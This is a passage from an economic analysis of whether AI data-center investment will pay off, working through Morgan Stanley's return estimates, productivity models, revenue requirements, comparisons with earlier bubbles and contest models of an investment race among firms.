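| Selling models on rented chips | Same token price and share, rent of $7.75 per chip per hour | $40.5 billion | $27.9 billion | 25% of revenue kept as profit after tax |

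The $7.6 billion covers depreciation, electricity and other running costs. The profits imply an investment of about $39 billion per gigawatt, close to the $41 billion calculated from Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. Equipment depreciation of about $5 billion a year suggests that the bank assumed a useful life of five or six years.

The first two results are very high. Revenue from renting is about twice Goldman Sachs's target of $11.6 billion per gigawatt, so rents could fall by about half before a data center missed that target. An owner that earned Morgan Stanley's figures every year would recover its investment in 2.2 years.

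The 25% for rented chips is weaker than it looks. It is a profit margin, though press reports list it beside the others as a return on capital. The bank also seems to have assumed that rented chips are busy every hour of the year, but owned chips only 75% of the time. With 410,000 chips each producing 2,750 tokens a second, the stated price and customer share give $40.5 billion of revenue only if the chips are always busy. At 75% they give $30.4 billion, the figure for owned chips. A developer that rented the chips all year but used them 75% of the time would pay $27.9 billion in rent to earn $30.4 billion, a margin of about 6% after tax. It could avoid this by paying only for the hours it used, but commitments like Anthropic's largely rule that out.

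The estimated return on owned chips depends heavily on the share of computing that serves customers, since chips used for research earn nothing directly. Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on research. If only a third of the computing served customers and nothing else changed, the return would fall from 46% to about 16%.

Morgan Stanley cautions that the estimates leave out research and staff costs, and that the cloud companies' reported margins will be lower for a while because they still rent out many older chips and sell ordinary cloud services. Good returns will also attract competitors. When the bank applied the same method to China, where a server costs about three times as much, the return on renting fell to 13%, according to 凤凰网's *大摩：中国AI，3年回本* (2026). American companies may face some of the same cost pressure, since Morgan Stanley expects Feynman, a future generation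 of Nvidia chips, to cost more than $50 billion per gigawatt, as 张 reports in *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元*. Those chips will have to earn far more than a GB300 to give the same return.

Morgan Stanley has a financial interest in whether the spending pays because, like other investment banks, it earns fees when companies sell shares or bonds. Its July report kept favorable views of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. In October it called Nvidia the best balance of risk and reward in AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Morgan Stanley’s favorite AI stock is 92% exposed*), although its own report described how suppliers suffer when an investment boom reverses. But the bank published enough of its assumptions for outsiders to test them.

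### If prices or use fall by a third

Most of a data center's costs are fixed once the owner has bought the chips, so cutting the price by a third reduces returns about as much as losing a third of the customers. The table below keeps Morgan Stanley's costs and changes only revenue. The same calculation gives a return on renting of 23% at $7 an hour and 39% at $10 an hour, which matches the bank's published range.

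| Business | Bank's estimate | Price or use down a third | Both down a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting out chips, return on capital | 31% | about 15% | about 5% |
| Selling models on owned chips, return on capital | 46% | about 26% | about 12% |
| Selling models on rented chips, profit margin | 25% | about –3% | heavy loss |

A cloud company would still do reasonably well after one of these shocks, and an integrated company such as Alphabet, which owns both chips and models, would do better. A developer that rents its chips would lose money unless its rent also fell, and then the cloud company would bear part of the loss. Even if prices held, chips that wore out in three years would cut the return on renting them out to just over 20%.

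A fall of a third is quite possible. Morgan Stanley argues that newer chips will let companies cut token prices by about 75% and keep the same margins, according to 费's *怎么看待AI大回调，大摩120页研报深度解读*. It calculates that a data center full of Blackwell chips keeps 58 cents of each dollar of token sales, and that one with Feynman chips would keep 90 cents at the same prices. Costs would fall from 42 cents per dollar of sales to 10, and prices could fall in proportion. The bank presents this as reassuring because cheaper tokens should attract many more customers, just as more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal in the nineteenth century.

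That benefits whoever owns the new chips. But a 75% price cut would reduce a GB300 data center's revenue from $30.4 billion to $7.6 billion, which equals its yearly costs and would leave its owner no return. More customers would not help much, because the chips are already in use three-quarters of the time.

The best reply is that the owner will have made its money by then. If rents start at $8.50 an hour and fall by a fifth every year for six years, the owner would still earn about 30% a year before tax, because the early years bring in so much. If rents started a third lower and fell at the same pace, the return would be about 7%. So the spending can still pay off as rents fall, provided they start near the 2026 level. That level is due in large part to the shortage, and rents may start lower for data centers that open in 2028.

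### The market for knowledge work

New data centers also need enough customers to fill them. Morgan Stanley expects the four largest hyperscalers' capacity to grow from about 36 gigawatts in 2025 to 144 in 2028. If each of the 108 added gigawatts earned the $22.9 billion a year that the bank assumes for rented capacity, the total would be about $2.5 trillion a year. The companies will use some of that capacity for their own search engines, advertising and research, but the figure is a rough guide to how much demand has to grow.

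Optimists think the market is large enough to repay the spending because AI companies can sell labor as well as software. Morgan Stanley puts the total market for generative AI at $50 trillion to $60 trillion a year, made up of $20 trillion to $30 trillion of knowledge work (jobs such as programming, accounting and law) and about $30 trillion of consumer spending. It forecasts that businesses will spend about $812 billion on AI in 2027, or 4% of the lower figure for knowledge work. The bank assumes that AI will spread as cloud computing did, and thinks it may spread faster because companies do not have to move all their systems first. About 25% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, could quantify their gains from AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 14% a year earlier.

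The savings also look large next to the price. The bank estimates that one use of AI saves about $55 of labor on average, while a task that AI agents complete for a business costs $2 to $5. If these figures are right, developers could charge much more before customers left. Workplace studies are more mixed on how much time people save, and employers gain financially from saved time only if they use it productively.

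Market totals of this kind are upper limits. Morgan Stanley's total is nearly twice the annual output of the United States. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, estimated its AI market at $26.5 trillion when it prepared to sell shares in May 2026. Wachter and Wachter point out that $22.7 trillion of that was an outside estimate of the whole digital economy.

The bond investment firm PIMCO instead started from computing capacity and worked out how much money it would have to earn. It estimated in 2025 that $200 billion of servers could handle typical use by 4.9 billion people a month, who would pay about $1.2 trillion a year at $20 each a month. If that money came entirely from replacing workers, labor's share of American national income would have to fall by 4 percentage points, almost as much as the 5 points it lost between 2000 and 2010, when much manufacturing moved abroad. PIMCO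 concluded that a large part of AI's value would probably have to come from new ideas and products. Optimists share this view and expect AI to produce those ideas and products.

### What the investment implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter use only companies' spending to try to measure how much AI must be improving its own sector. Their method, revealed preference, infers people's beliefs from their choices. A company that buys chips presumably expects them to be profitable, so the size of its purchases shows how much it expects them to earn.

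The paper first estimates the AI sector's capital before the boom. The five largest spenders invested $155 billion in 2022, and the paper assumes that this was just enough to replace what wore out. If equipment lasts four years, a quarter of it wears out each year, so the sector's capital was $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion.

The five companies' investment from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion (226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090). Part of that replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest adds to the capital stock. In the paper's model, each extra chip adds less than the one before it, so companies want more capital only if productivity rises. If productivity grows by a factor of G, they want G times as much capital.

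For simplicity, the paper treats the whole expansion as happening in the first year. In that year the companies replace a quarter of the old capital and add G – 1 times the old capital. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new, larger stock. Measured in multiples of the original $620 billion, the total is:

2,452 / 620 = 0.25 + (G – 1) + 3 × 0.25 × G

Solving for G gives:

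G = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

AI-sector productivity must therefore have risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level for the spending to break even, meaning that the spending earns exactly the return investors require. This figure is the same whatever return they require, as long as that return does not change. Productivity growth of this size would raise the sector's output by 93% with the same equipment, and to 2.7 times its earlier level once companies had expanded their capital to match.

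The result is fairly stable: the formula gives 2.3 if the equipment lasts six years and 3.0 if it lasts three. A greater weakness is that 44% of the total is the paper's own estimate of what the companies would spend in 2027. If 2027 spending only equaled the 2026 forecast, productivity would need to rise 2.4 times. The latest forecasts suggest higher spending, since Alphabet now expects to spend about $300 billion in 2027, against the paper's estimate of $255 billion.

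Wachter and Wachter then consider two more possible jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with an independent 50% chance of happening.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1.2 trillion |
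| "Singularity" | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3.2 trillion |

In the moderate case, AI grows from about 3% of the economy before the boom to about 8%, which makes the whole economy about 5% larger. Even this gain is far above the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by 0.7% over ten years.

The other two rows rest on much less evidence. The paper uses a 50% chance of another jump because that expresses the greatest uncertainty, and no spending figure supports it. The probability-weighted average of the scenarios is about 26% of extra GDP, and more than half of that comes from the singularity row. For the years after 2030, the paper uses a 4% yearly chance of another jump, derived from stock prices. If investors have been too optimistic about AI, that number is too high as well.

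The paper acknowledges the main limit of its method, which is that it recovers "the productivity boom that managers believe has occurred." Managers can be wrong, as those who laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s were. They can also overbuild because they are racing one another. To allow for that, the paper repeats the calculation for each company as if it had no rivals, and the required rise in productivity ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. This shows that every company is spending as though it expects large gains, but not that their expectations are compatible, because several companies may be counting on the same customers.

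Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter works at Point72, an investment firm. They state that the paper does not represent the firm's views. They acknowledge that the boom appears in investment data "but not yet in productivity data," and that if the productivity gains never come, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history."

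### A small chance of a very large payoff

Some people think the spending makes sense even if a large payoff is unlikely, because data centers take years to build and a company that waits until AI can do most cognitive work will have none when the demand arrives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described "a country of geniuses in a datacenter," with millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Wachter and Wachter equate this with 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. To produce that much, the AI sector would have to grow about 22-fold from its expected size at the end of 2027.

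Their model shows how the chance of another jump affects investment today. The best capital stock for 2029 is $1.67 trillion if there is no chance of a jump and $2.97 trillion if the chance is 50%. In the model, if the jump does not come, the extra capital still earns something but loses about $100 billion overall that year. If it does come, the extra capital gains about $300 billion.

With those stakes, though, building the full extra $1.3 trillion pays only if the chance of a jump is above about one in four. In the model, a 10% chance justifies only 14% more capital, and a 4% chance only 6% more. A small chance justifies heavy spending only when the payoff is enormous. A 10% chance of Amodei's 22-fold growth in one year would justify more than doubling the capital stock, and even a 3% chance would justify about a third more capital.

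Nobody can determine the chance of the payoff or its size from 2026 sales figures, or measure either directly. Raising the chance from 3% to 10%, or the payoff from 3-fold to 22-fold, changes the right amount of investment by hundreds of billions of dollars. The companies would also have to replace their chips every few years until the payoff came, and then keep enough of it instead of losing it to rivals or to customers through lower prices.

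## The case that the returns will fall short

Some people who expect the spending to disappoint doubt that the income will arrive before the chips wear out, or that AI will add enough to the economy to pay for them. Others think customers will keep most of the benefit. Few of these skeptics think AI is useless, but investors can lose money on a useful technology. In several earlier booms, they lost heavily on technologies that went on to transform the economy.

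### Revenue may come too late

In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026), Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have invested about $1.2 trillion in AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in revenue from it. Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Cummings both work at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

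The gap of about $920 billion is weak evidence by itself. More than half of what the largest spenders invest between 2024 and 2026 falls in 2026, so much of the equipment has had only months to earn anything. Bernstein and Cummings therefore also estimated the future revenue needed to repay the investment, using a discounted cash flow model similar to the repayment formula described earlier. The lower figures in the table are the revenue the companies would need to break even after paying lenders and shareholders for the use of their money. The higher figures are what they would need to match the return on their existing businesses.

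| Spending to repay | Revenue needed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| About $1.2 trillion since 2024 | $2.4–3.8 trillion | Next six years |
| – | $520–850 billion | Next year alone |
| $5.7 trillion forecast for 2026 to 2030 | $13.1–18.7 trillion | Next ten years |

The second row is three to four and a half times what the six companies earn from AI now, which implies current revenue of about $180 billion a year. Bernstein and Cummings calculated a rise of that size for one year only, but Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, a report for Axios, wrote that revenue must triple or quadruple next year and every year after that for a decade. Tripling ten times is a 59,000-fold rise, which would take the companies' AI revenue to nearly 90 times world output.

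They also write that revenue would have to increase 13 to 45 times in six years, which does not follow from their totals. Spread over six years, $2.4 trillion is $400 billion a year, a little over twice current annual revenue, and $3.8 trillion is about $630 billion a year, about three and a half times current annual revenue. The 13 seems to come from dividing six years of required revenue by one year of actual revenue.

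The ten-year totals better show how hard the task is. Starting from $180 billion, revenue growing about 35% a year for ten years would total $13.1 trillion, and 41% growth would give $18.7 trillion. The required rates are somewhat higher, because later revenue is worth less. Azure and Google Cloud both grew faster than that in the third quarter of 2026, so the companies are ahead of the pace for now. They would have to sustain it until AI revenue reached $3.6 trillion to $5.6 trillion a year.

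These totals equal $2.30 to $3.30 of revenue for each dollar invested. Goldman Sachs's September assumptions require only about $1.40 over the five years it expects equipment to last. Bernstein and Cummings probably assume that running costs and taxes take more of each dollar of revenue, which would explain much of their disagreement with the bank.

*A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026) cites a comparison by Callum Williams of The Economist, in which several independent estimates put the AI revenue required by 2030 at $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion a year. That is five or six times current revenue by the broadest count, and reaching it would take growth of 50% to 57% a year. Gartner, a technology research firm, calculates that data centers need a total of $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 but will get at most $3.6 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying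 for itself*).

Returns may be delayed because businesses take a long time to reorganize around a new technology. Electricity supplied 5% of mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80%. The gains came once factories had rearranged their floors to suit electric motors. If AI follows a similar path, chips bought in 2026 will be scrapped before most customers have learned to use AI well. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes AI as currently absorbing resources faster than it generates returns.

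Optimists reply that successful companies often lose money for years, as Amazon, Uber and Tesla did. Bernstein and Cummings answer that the losses are much larger this time. In 2025, Anthropic lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.60, more than double Uber's rate in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. But the comparison was out of date within months. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss was about 3 cents per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI's was still $1.09, so the argument now fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic.

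Cummings himself told Axios that he expects "trillions of dollars of profits" eventually, but later than the investment requires. The delay becomes more expensive if interest rates rise, and his analysis with Bernstein assumes that the cost of capital does not rise much. AI's success could itself raise that cost. In the model that Wachter and Wachter use to infer large productivity gains from the companies' spending, the prospect of rapid but risky growth adds about half a percentage point to safe interest rates and three points to the extra return that shareholders demand. Raising the target return from 10% to 13.5% would increase the yearly sum needed to repay 2026's spending by about 14%.

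### AI may add too little to the economy

Revenue has to come from some benefit to customers, so economists have also tried to estimate how large that benefit will be. The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. For example, if AI cut the cost of a tenth of all tasks by 20%, the economy could produce about 2% more with the same labor and capital, which economists call a 2% rise in total factor productivity.

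Acemoglu built his estimate in four steps:

1. AI could do or speed up tasks that account for 19.9% of the economy, according to research on what language models can do.
2. Only 23% of those tasks would be worth automating within ten years. He took this share from a study of image recognition, which found that many systems would cost more than the labor they saved. That leaves 4.6% of the economy.
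3. Two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support, found an average labor saving of 27%. Labor makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost would fall 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years.

He then lowered the result to 0.53%, because AI will probably save less on harder tasks than it did in experiments with easy ones.

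The second step of Acemoglu's calculation is now the most out of date. By Morgan Stanley's figures, using AI now costs a small fraction of the labor it saves, so its price rules out far fewer tasks than in 2024. Estimates for the first and third steps have risen too. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumed in 2025 that generative AI could substantially affect 40% of the economy and that labor savings would eventually reach 40%. The table below repeats Acemoglu's calculation with higher inputs. The dollar amounts assume annual American output of about $31 trillion.

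| | Share of tasks affected | Labor saved on each | Productivity gain | Worth per year in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% | $200 billion |
| A fifth of tasks | 20% | 27% | 2.9% | $890 billion |
| A fifth of tasks, larger savings | 20% | 40% | 4.3% | $1.3 trillion |
| All the tasks Penn Wharton counts | 40% | 40% | 8.6% | $2.7 trillion |

The second and third rows seem the most reasonable for 2026. A fifth of the economy covers either all the tasks on Acemoglu's original list or half of those on Penn Wharton's, and no company has automated everything AI could do. The fourth row is close to an upper limit for this method.

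The last column is also roughly the most that American businesses could pay for AI without losing money on it, because the experiments measured the labor saved without subtracting the price of the software. World output is about four times America's, so if the whole world gained at the same rate, Acemoglu's original figure would be worth about $800 billion a year. That is no more than a third of the $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion that skeptics say the industry needs by 2030, so the spending cannot pay off on his numbers. In the third row, the world gains about $5.3 trillion, and AI companies would need to collect around half of it. Even this comparison is too favorable to the spending, because the table gives gains after ten years and the revenue has to arrive in four.

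Other economists who have worked through the same problem mostly arrive at more than Acemoglu did:

| Estimate | Gain |
|---|---|
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief, for the OECD (2024) | 0.25 to 0.6 points of productivity growth a year, or 2.5% to 6% over a decade |
| Aghion and Bunel, *AI and Growth* (2024) | Median of 0.68 points a year, or about 7% over a decade |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 |
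| Anthropic (2025) | 1.8 points of labor productivity growth a year, or almost 20% over a decade |

Penn Wharton's figure is low despite its generous inputs because it assumes businesses adopt AI gradually, so the argument is again about timing. Anthropic, which sells AI, gives the highest estimate. It used its own model, Claude, to judge how long tasks would have taken without AI, and assumed that the whole economy would adopt the technology within ten years.

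Optimists object that all these calculations cover cheaper ways of doing existing work and leave out new products, new industries and faster research. The objection is fair, and Acemoglu acknowledged that he left out new tasks, but those who make it concede that ordinary savings will not be enough. Bain, whose $2 trillion estimate helped start the debate, now holds that AI must create new sources of growth to justify the investment (Quinn (2026), in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*). Wachter and Wachter's range of 5% to 58% extra GDP by 2030 doesn't settle the matter. They infer its low end from the same spending that skeptics think is mistaken, and the rest of the range assumes further jumps in productivity.

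### Customers may keep the gains

AI could add trillions to the economy and still be a poor investment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, compares AI developers to airlines. Air travel changed how the world lives and works, but passengers got most of the benefit. Airlines sell nearly the same thing as their rivals, have very high fixed costs and usually keep only a few cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. American, Delta and United have all been through bankruptcy since 2000.

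Once the owner of a data center has bought its chips, it does better to rent them out at any price above the cost of running them than to leave them idle, just as an airline would rather sell a seat cheaply than fly with it empty. On Goldman's figures, a gigawatt of capacity needs $11.6 billion of revenue a year to give investors their return but costs only about $836 million a year to run. Rents have stayed high in 2026 because there is no glut. If one developed, competition could push rents down by more than 90% before owners had a reason to switch the chips off.

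Open-weight models pose a similar threat to developers, and sooner. Their makers publish them for anyone to download and run, so a customer pays for computing but nothing for the model. The best are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months, but many business tasks don't need the leading model. Bernstein and Cummings note that companies have begun to cut back on AI spending, and that large firms such as AT&T are moving more of their work to open models. Bernstein and Cummings think the developers may lack a strong competitive position, since they own little of the infrastructure they use and have no other business to pay for their losses.

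Cheap models do less harm to cloud companies than to model developers, because many customers will run open models on chips rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Bernstein and Cummings expect the cloud companies to suffer anyway, because a developer that loses its customers to open models will buy less computing and the cloud companies' stakes in it will fall in value. Some computing could also move from data centers to phones, vehicles and factory equipment, which Van Nieuwerburgh lists among the changes that could permanently weaken demand for large campuses.

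Sales so far are decent evidence for the optimists. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by only about 3%, and that revenue still grew by almost half from the previous quarter. If customers saw the cheapest adequate model as a perfect substitute for Anthropic's, the company could not have charged enough for its revenue to outgrow its computing bill so quickly. But its growth rate fell by two-thirds in a single quarter, and many of its customers can leave with little notice.

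History suggests that sellers of new technology usually keep little of its value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. He counted only profits above the normal return on capital, so his estimate is not evidence that AI investors will lose money, though people often cite it that way. A data center that earned exactly the normal return would count as zero in his figures, even though its owners would have earned a fair return. His result is more worrying for anyone who bought AI shares at prices that assume exceptional profits.

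#### Better algorithms

Some skeptics fear that the chips will stand idle because researchers will find ways to do the same work with fewer of them. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a rival with a much smaller budget could match a given model three years later with about 1/216 of the computing, which would make it hard for the first developer to recover what it spent.

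Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the skeptics some support in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, the one-gigawatt data center that Morgan Stanley analyzed, with 410,000 chips, could perform 10^26 operations in about three days.

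The final training of a new model fills very little of the capacity that companies are building, so the rest has to go to experiments and to answering customers. Kaplan still considers computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to discover better algorithms, and research already takes most of Anthropic's computing budget. Research can keep using the chips for as long as investors fund it. But chips earn money directly only when customers use them, and customers would have to want vastly more AI as each answer got cheaper, as optimists assume when they compare AI with steam engines and coal.

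### What happened in earlier booms

In the September 2026 draft of his study of AI financing, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American investment in AI data centers, power and equipment will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year, up from 2.8% in his March draft. The table compares this with earlier booms. The railroad and telecom figures come from the September draft, as reported in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), and the electrification and highway figures come from the March draft. The last column is the yearly share multiplied by the number of years.

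| Boom in the United States | Years | Share of GDP per year | Total, as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1870–1890 | 2.24% | 47% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | 23% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% | 29% |
| Telecom and fiber | 1996–2003 | 1.10% | 9% |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.63% | 29% |

AI has by far the highest yearly figure. Its total would match that of the highways and fall well short of that of the railroads, which Americans built over two decades. The comparison is rough. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings in October that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it excludes locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure is also a forecast. It already assumes that companies will never build 227 of the 527 gigawatts in his model, and they could cancel more.

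Railroads, electricity and the internet all repaid the country many times over, but many of the people who financed them did badly. After the panic of 1893, railroads with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed in 1932, and many small shareholders lost their savings. The Nasdaq index, which included most of the dot-com companies, rose more than fivefold between 1995 and its peak in March 2000, then lost almost four-fifths of its value by October 2002. It did not pass its 2000 high until 2015. The telecom company WorldCom filed what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

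In most of these cases, heavy borrowing turned a disappointment into a collapse. Van Nieuwerburgh likewise concludes that financial stress often follows when a fast, debt-funded expansion meets weak demand or tighter credit. He thinks it is too early to say that AI poses that danger to the financial system, and he notes that the hyperscalers are far stronger than most earlier builders. The telecom companies also laid far more cable than anyone could use at the time, while AI chips are in short supply. But that shortage is at data centers already open, and the losses in earlier booms came from what companies had ordered near the peak. Some of those assets were still useful decades later, but this helped the public more than the original investors.

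### Trying to measure a bubble

A bubble is a period in which prices or investment exceed what realistic future profits can support. Nobody can observe future profits, so economists look for signs that accompanied past bubbles.

One sign is the high Shiller price-earnings ratio, which divides the price of American shares by their average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, reports that the ratio rose above 40 in November 2025. It has been above 30 in only six periods since 1871, the first of which began shortly before the crash of 1929. However, the ratio is a poor guide to when prices will fall. The latest period began in December 2023, and anyone who sold then missed years of gains.

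Owen Lamont, an economist at the investment firm Acadian, watches for four signs of a bubble: high prices, a widespread belief that prices are too high but will keep rising, heavy sales of new shares, and a rush of new investors. In January 2026 he thought AI was not yet a bubble. By November he put the chance at 70%, according to *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In between, companies including SpaceX, Anthropic and Alphabet had sold a good deal of new stock. Companies tend to sell shares when they think the price is good, so heavy selling is a bad sign for buyers.

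Researchers at the University of Cambridge and London Business School used press coverage to estimate the probability of a bubble, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. They had language models read about 796,000 articles from The Economist, pick out the roughly 468,000 that discussed financial markets in substance, and score each of those for signs of speculation. The researchers then fed the scores into three statistical models, which weighted them differently. One put the probability of an AI bubble at 97% in September 2026, slightly above its estimate before the dot-com crash.

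Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) reports that one model put the risk of an AI bubble at 97%, but the other two gave about 40%. The index is based on articles from 1843 to 2013, so the 2026 readings extend it well beyond the period those articles cover. The researchers also had only 22 bubbles in ten countries to learn from, which is very few for a model that must also learn to ignore false alarms.

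There were many false alarms. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, about three and a half times the actual frequency of 5.7%, according to *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Marco Grotteria, who co-wrote the study, argues that the useful signal is whether journalists are "warning louder than usual," and thinks they are. According to Sputnik, a crash followed every time the index rose above 40% to 50%. The two lower readings are at the edge of that range and the highest is far above it, so all three are grounds for concern, but only the highest suggests near certainty.

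Investors cannot use any of these measures to determine when to sell. Bernstein and Cummings first called AI a bubble in October 2025, and over the following year the stock market rose 15% and AI shares more than 25%.

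## The case that each company's choice makes sense and the total is too large

Several companies are making separate decisions about AI spending, each knowing that its rivals are building too, and choices that make sense for each company can add up to more than the market will repay. The two previous cases leave this out because they treat the spending as one investment that will either pay off or not. Other economists argue that a wave of optimistic spending can change the economy enough to keep itself going, or that a bubble can ruin its investors and still leave something useful behind. On all of these views, "justified" and "bubble" are too crude as labels.

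### A race for one prize

Economists often describe races with a model that Gordon Tullock developed to study lobbying. As Sheremeta (2014), in *Behavior in Contests*, sets it out, n firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. A firm gets none of its money back if it loses. If it spends x while its rivals together spend S, its expected profit is:

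V × x / (x + S) − x

The firm should keep spending until another dollar adds only one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × S / (x + S)² = 1. If all the firms are alike, S is (n − 1) times x, and solving for x gives:

each firm's spending = V × (n − 1) / n²

total spending = V × (n − 1) / n

With five firms and a prize of $1 trillion, each firm spends $160 billion, for a total of $800 billion. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $200 billion, so it expects a profit of $40 billion.

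No firm gains by cutting back alone. One that spent only $100 billion while the others each kept spending $160 billion would have a 13.5% chance of winning and an expected profit of $35 billion. If all five halved their spending to $80 billion, their chances would stay the same and each would expect a profit of $120 billion. But an agreement to do this would be hard to keep, because any firm that then raised its spending to about $246 billion would expect a profit of $189 billion. Competition law would also usually forbid such an agreement.

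Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, a paper for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, calls this a "strategic trap" and argues that heavy investment is the best choice for a large firm whatever its rivals do. That claim goes further than the contest model, in which a firm's best amount depends on what its rivals spend. If they had together spent the full $1 trillion, the firm should spend nothing.

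The formula also gives a rough estimate of the prize that would explain the actual spending. The $730 billion that four companies forecast for 2026 implies a prize of about $970 billion. The $5.9 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects six companies to spend between 2026 and 2030 implies a prize of about $7.1 trillion, before subtracting the cost of the data centers. These estimates are probably too high, because a company that loses the AI race can still rent out its data centers, while the loser of a lobbying contest gets nothing. A race also weakens the inference that Wachter and Wachter draw from capital expenditure, since a company may spend heavily mainly to avoid losing.

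### Several winners, or too much confidence

The result depends on how many firms can win, how strongly spending affects the outcome and how well firms judge their chances. The table holds the number of firms at five and the total prize at $1 trillion, and changes one other assumption at a time. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Version of the race | Each firm spends | All five spend | Expected profit of each |
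|---|---|---|---|
| One winner | 160 | 800 | 40 |
| Two winners, 500 each | 135 | 675 | 65 |
| Three winners, 333 each | 104 | 522 | 96 |
| Spending matters less | 80 | 400 | 120 |
| Spending matters more | 200 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Each firm thinks its dollars count double | 222 | 1,111 | –22, though each expects 111 |

With two winners, the firms that miss the first prize compete again for the second, so a dollar spent by the leader is partly wasted and every firm spends less. But if the firms divide the market in proportion to their spending, they spend as much as they would with a single winner. Each gets $200 billion for certain instead of a one-in-five chance of $1 trillion, and an extra dollar of spending is worth the same in both cases. A market with room for several AI companies can therefore still attract too much investment.

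The fourth and fifth rows use a formula from *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), a paper on the design of contests. In the fourth row, a firm that spends four times as much as a rival is only twice as likely as that rival to win. In the fifth, it is almost six times as likely, and the five firms together spend as much as the prize is worth. A formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the same total as the fourth row if the cost of building rises with the square of the amount built. Shortages of chips and electricity make each additional unit more expensive to build, so they may be limiting total spending.

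The last row uses the model in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025), in which each firm overestimates the effect of its own spending. If five firms each think their dollars count double, each believes it has a one-in-three chance of winning. Those beliefs add up to 167%, and together the firms spend more than the prize is worth. Overconfidence also draws more firms into a race. With only two firms, however, it lowers spending, because each already thinks it is likely to win.

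People overspend in laboratory contests. Across 30 that Sheremeta reviewed, participants typically spent 72% more than the model predicts. In one experiment, more than 40% of them paid to compete for a prize of zero, apparently because they liked winning. The participants were mostly students playing for small sums, and a company with a finance department ought to do better. Still, executives may want to win too, and Santos-Pinto and Sekeris cite research that found overconfidence among chief executives.

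The idea that competition can speed up research too much long predates generative AI. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that rivalry in research raises innovation, possibly past the level that is best for society. The result can be "excessively fast research with insufficient risk-taking," as laboratories rush to pursue similar approaches and neglect unusual ones. According to *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, an industry can do too much research even when each firm does less than would be best for society, because too many firms take part.

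None of these models proves that AI spending is too high for society. They leave out, or count separately, the benefits to customers and to other companies that copy an idea. Firms don't take those benefits into account, which tends to make them invest too little. If William Nordhaus was right that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, this effect could be large. The models better support the claim that investors as a group will earn less than each company's plans suggest.

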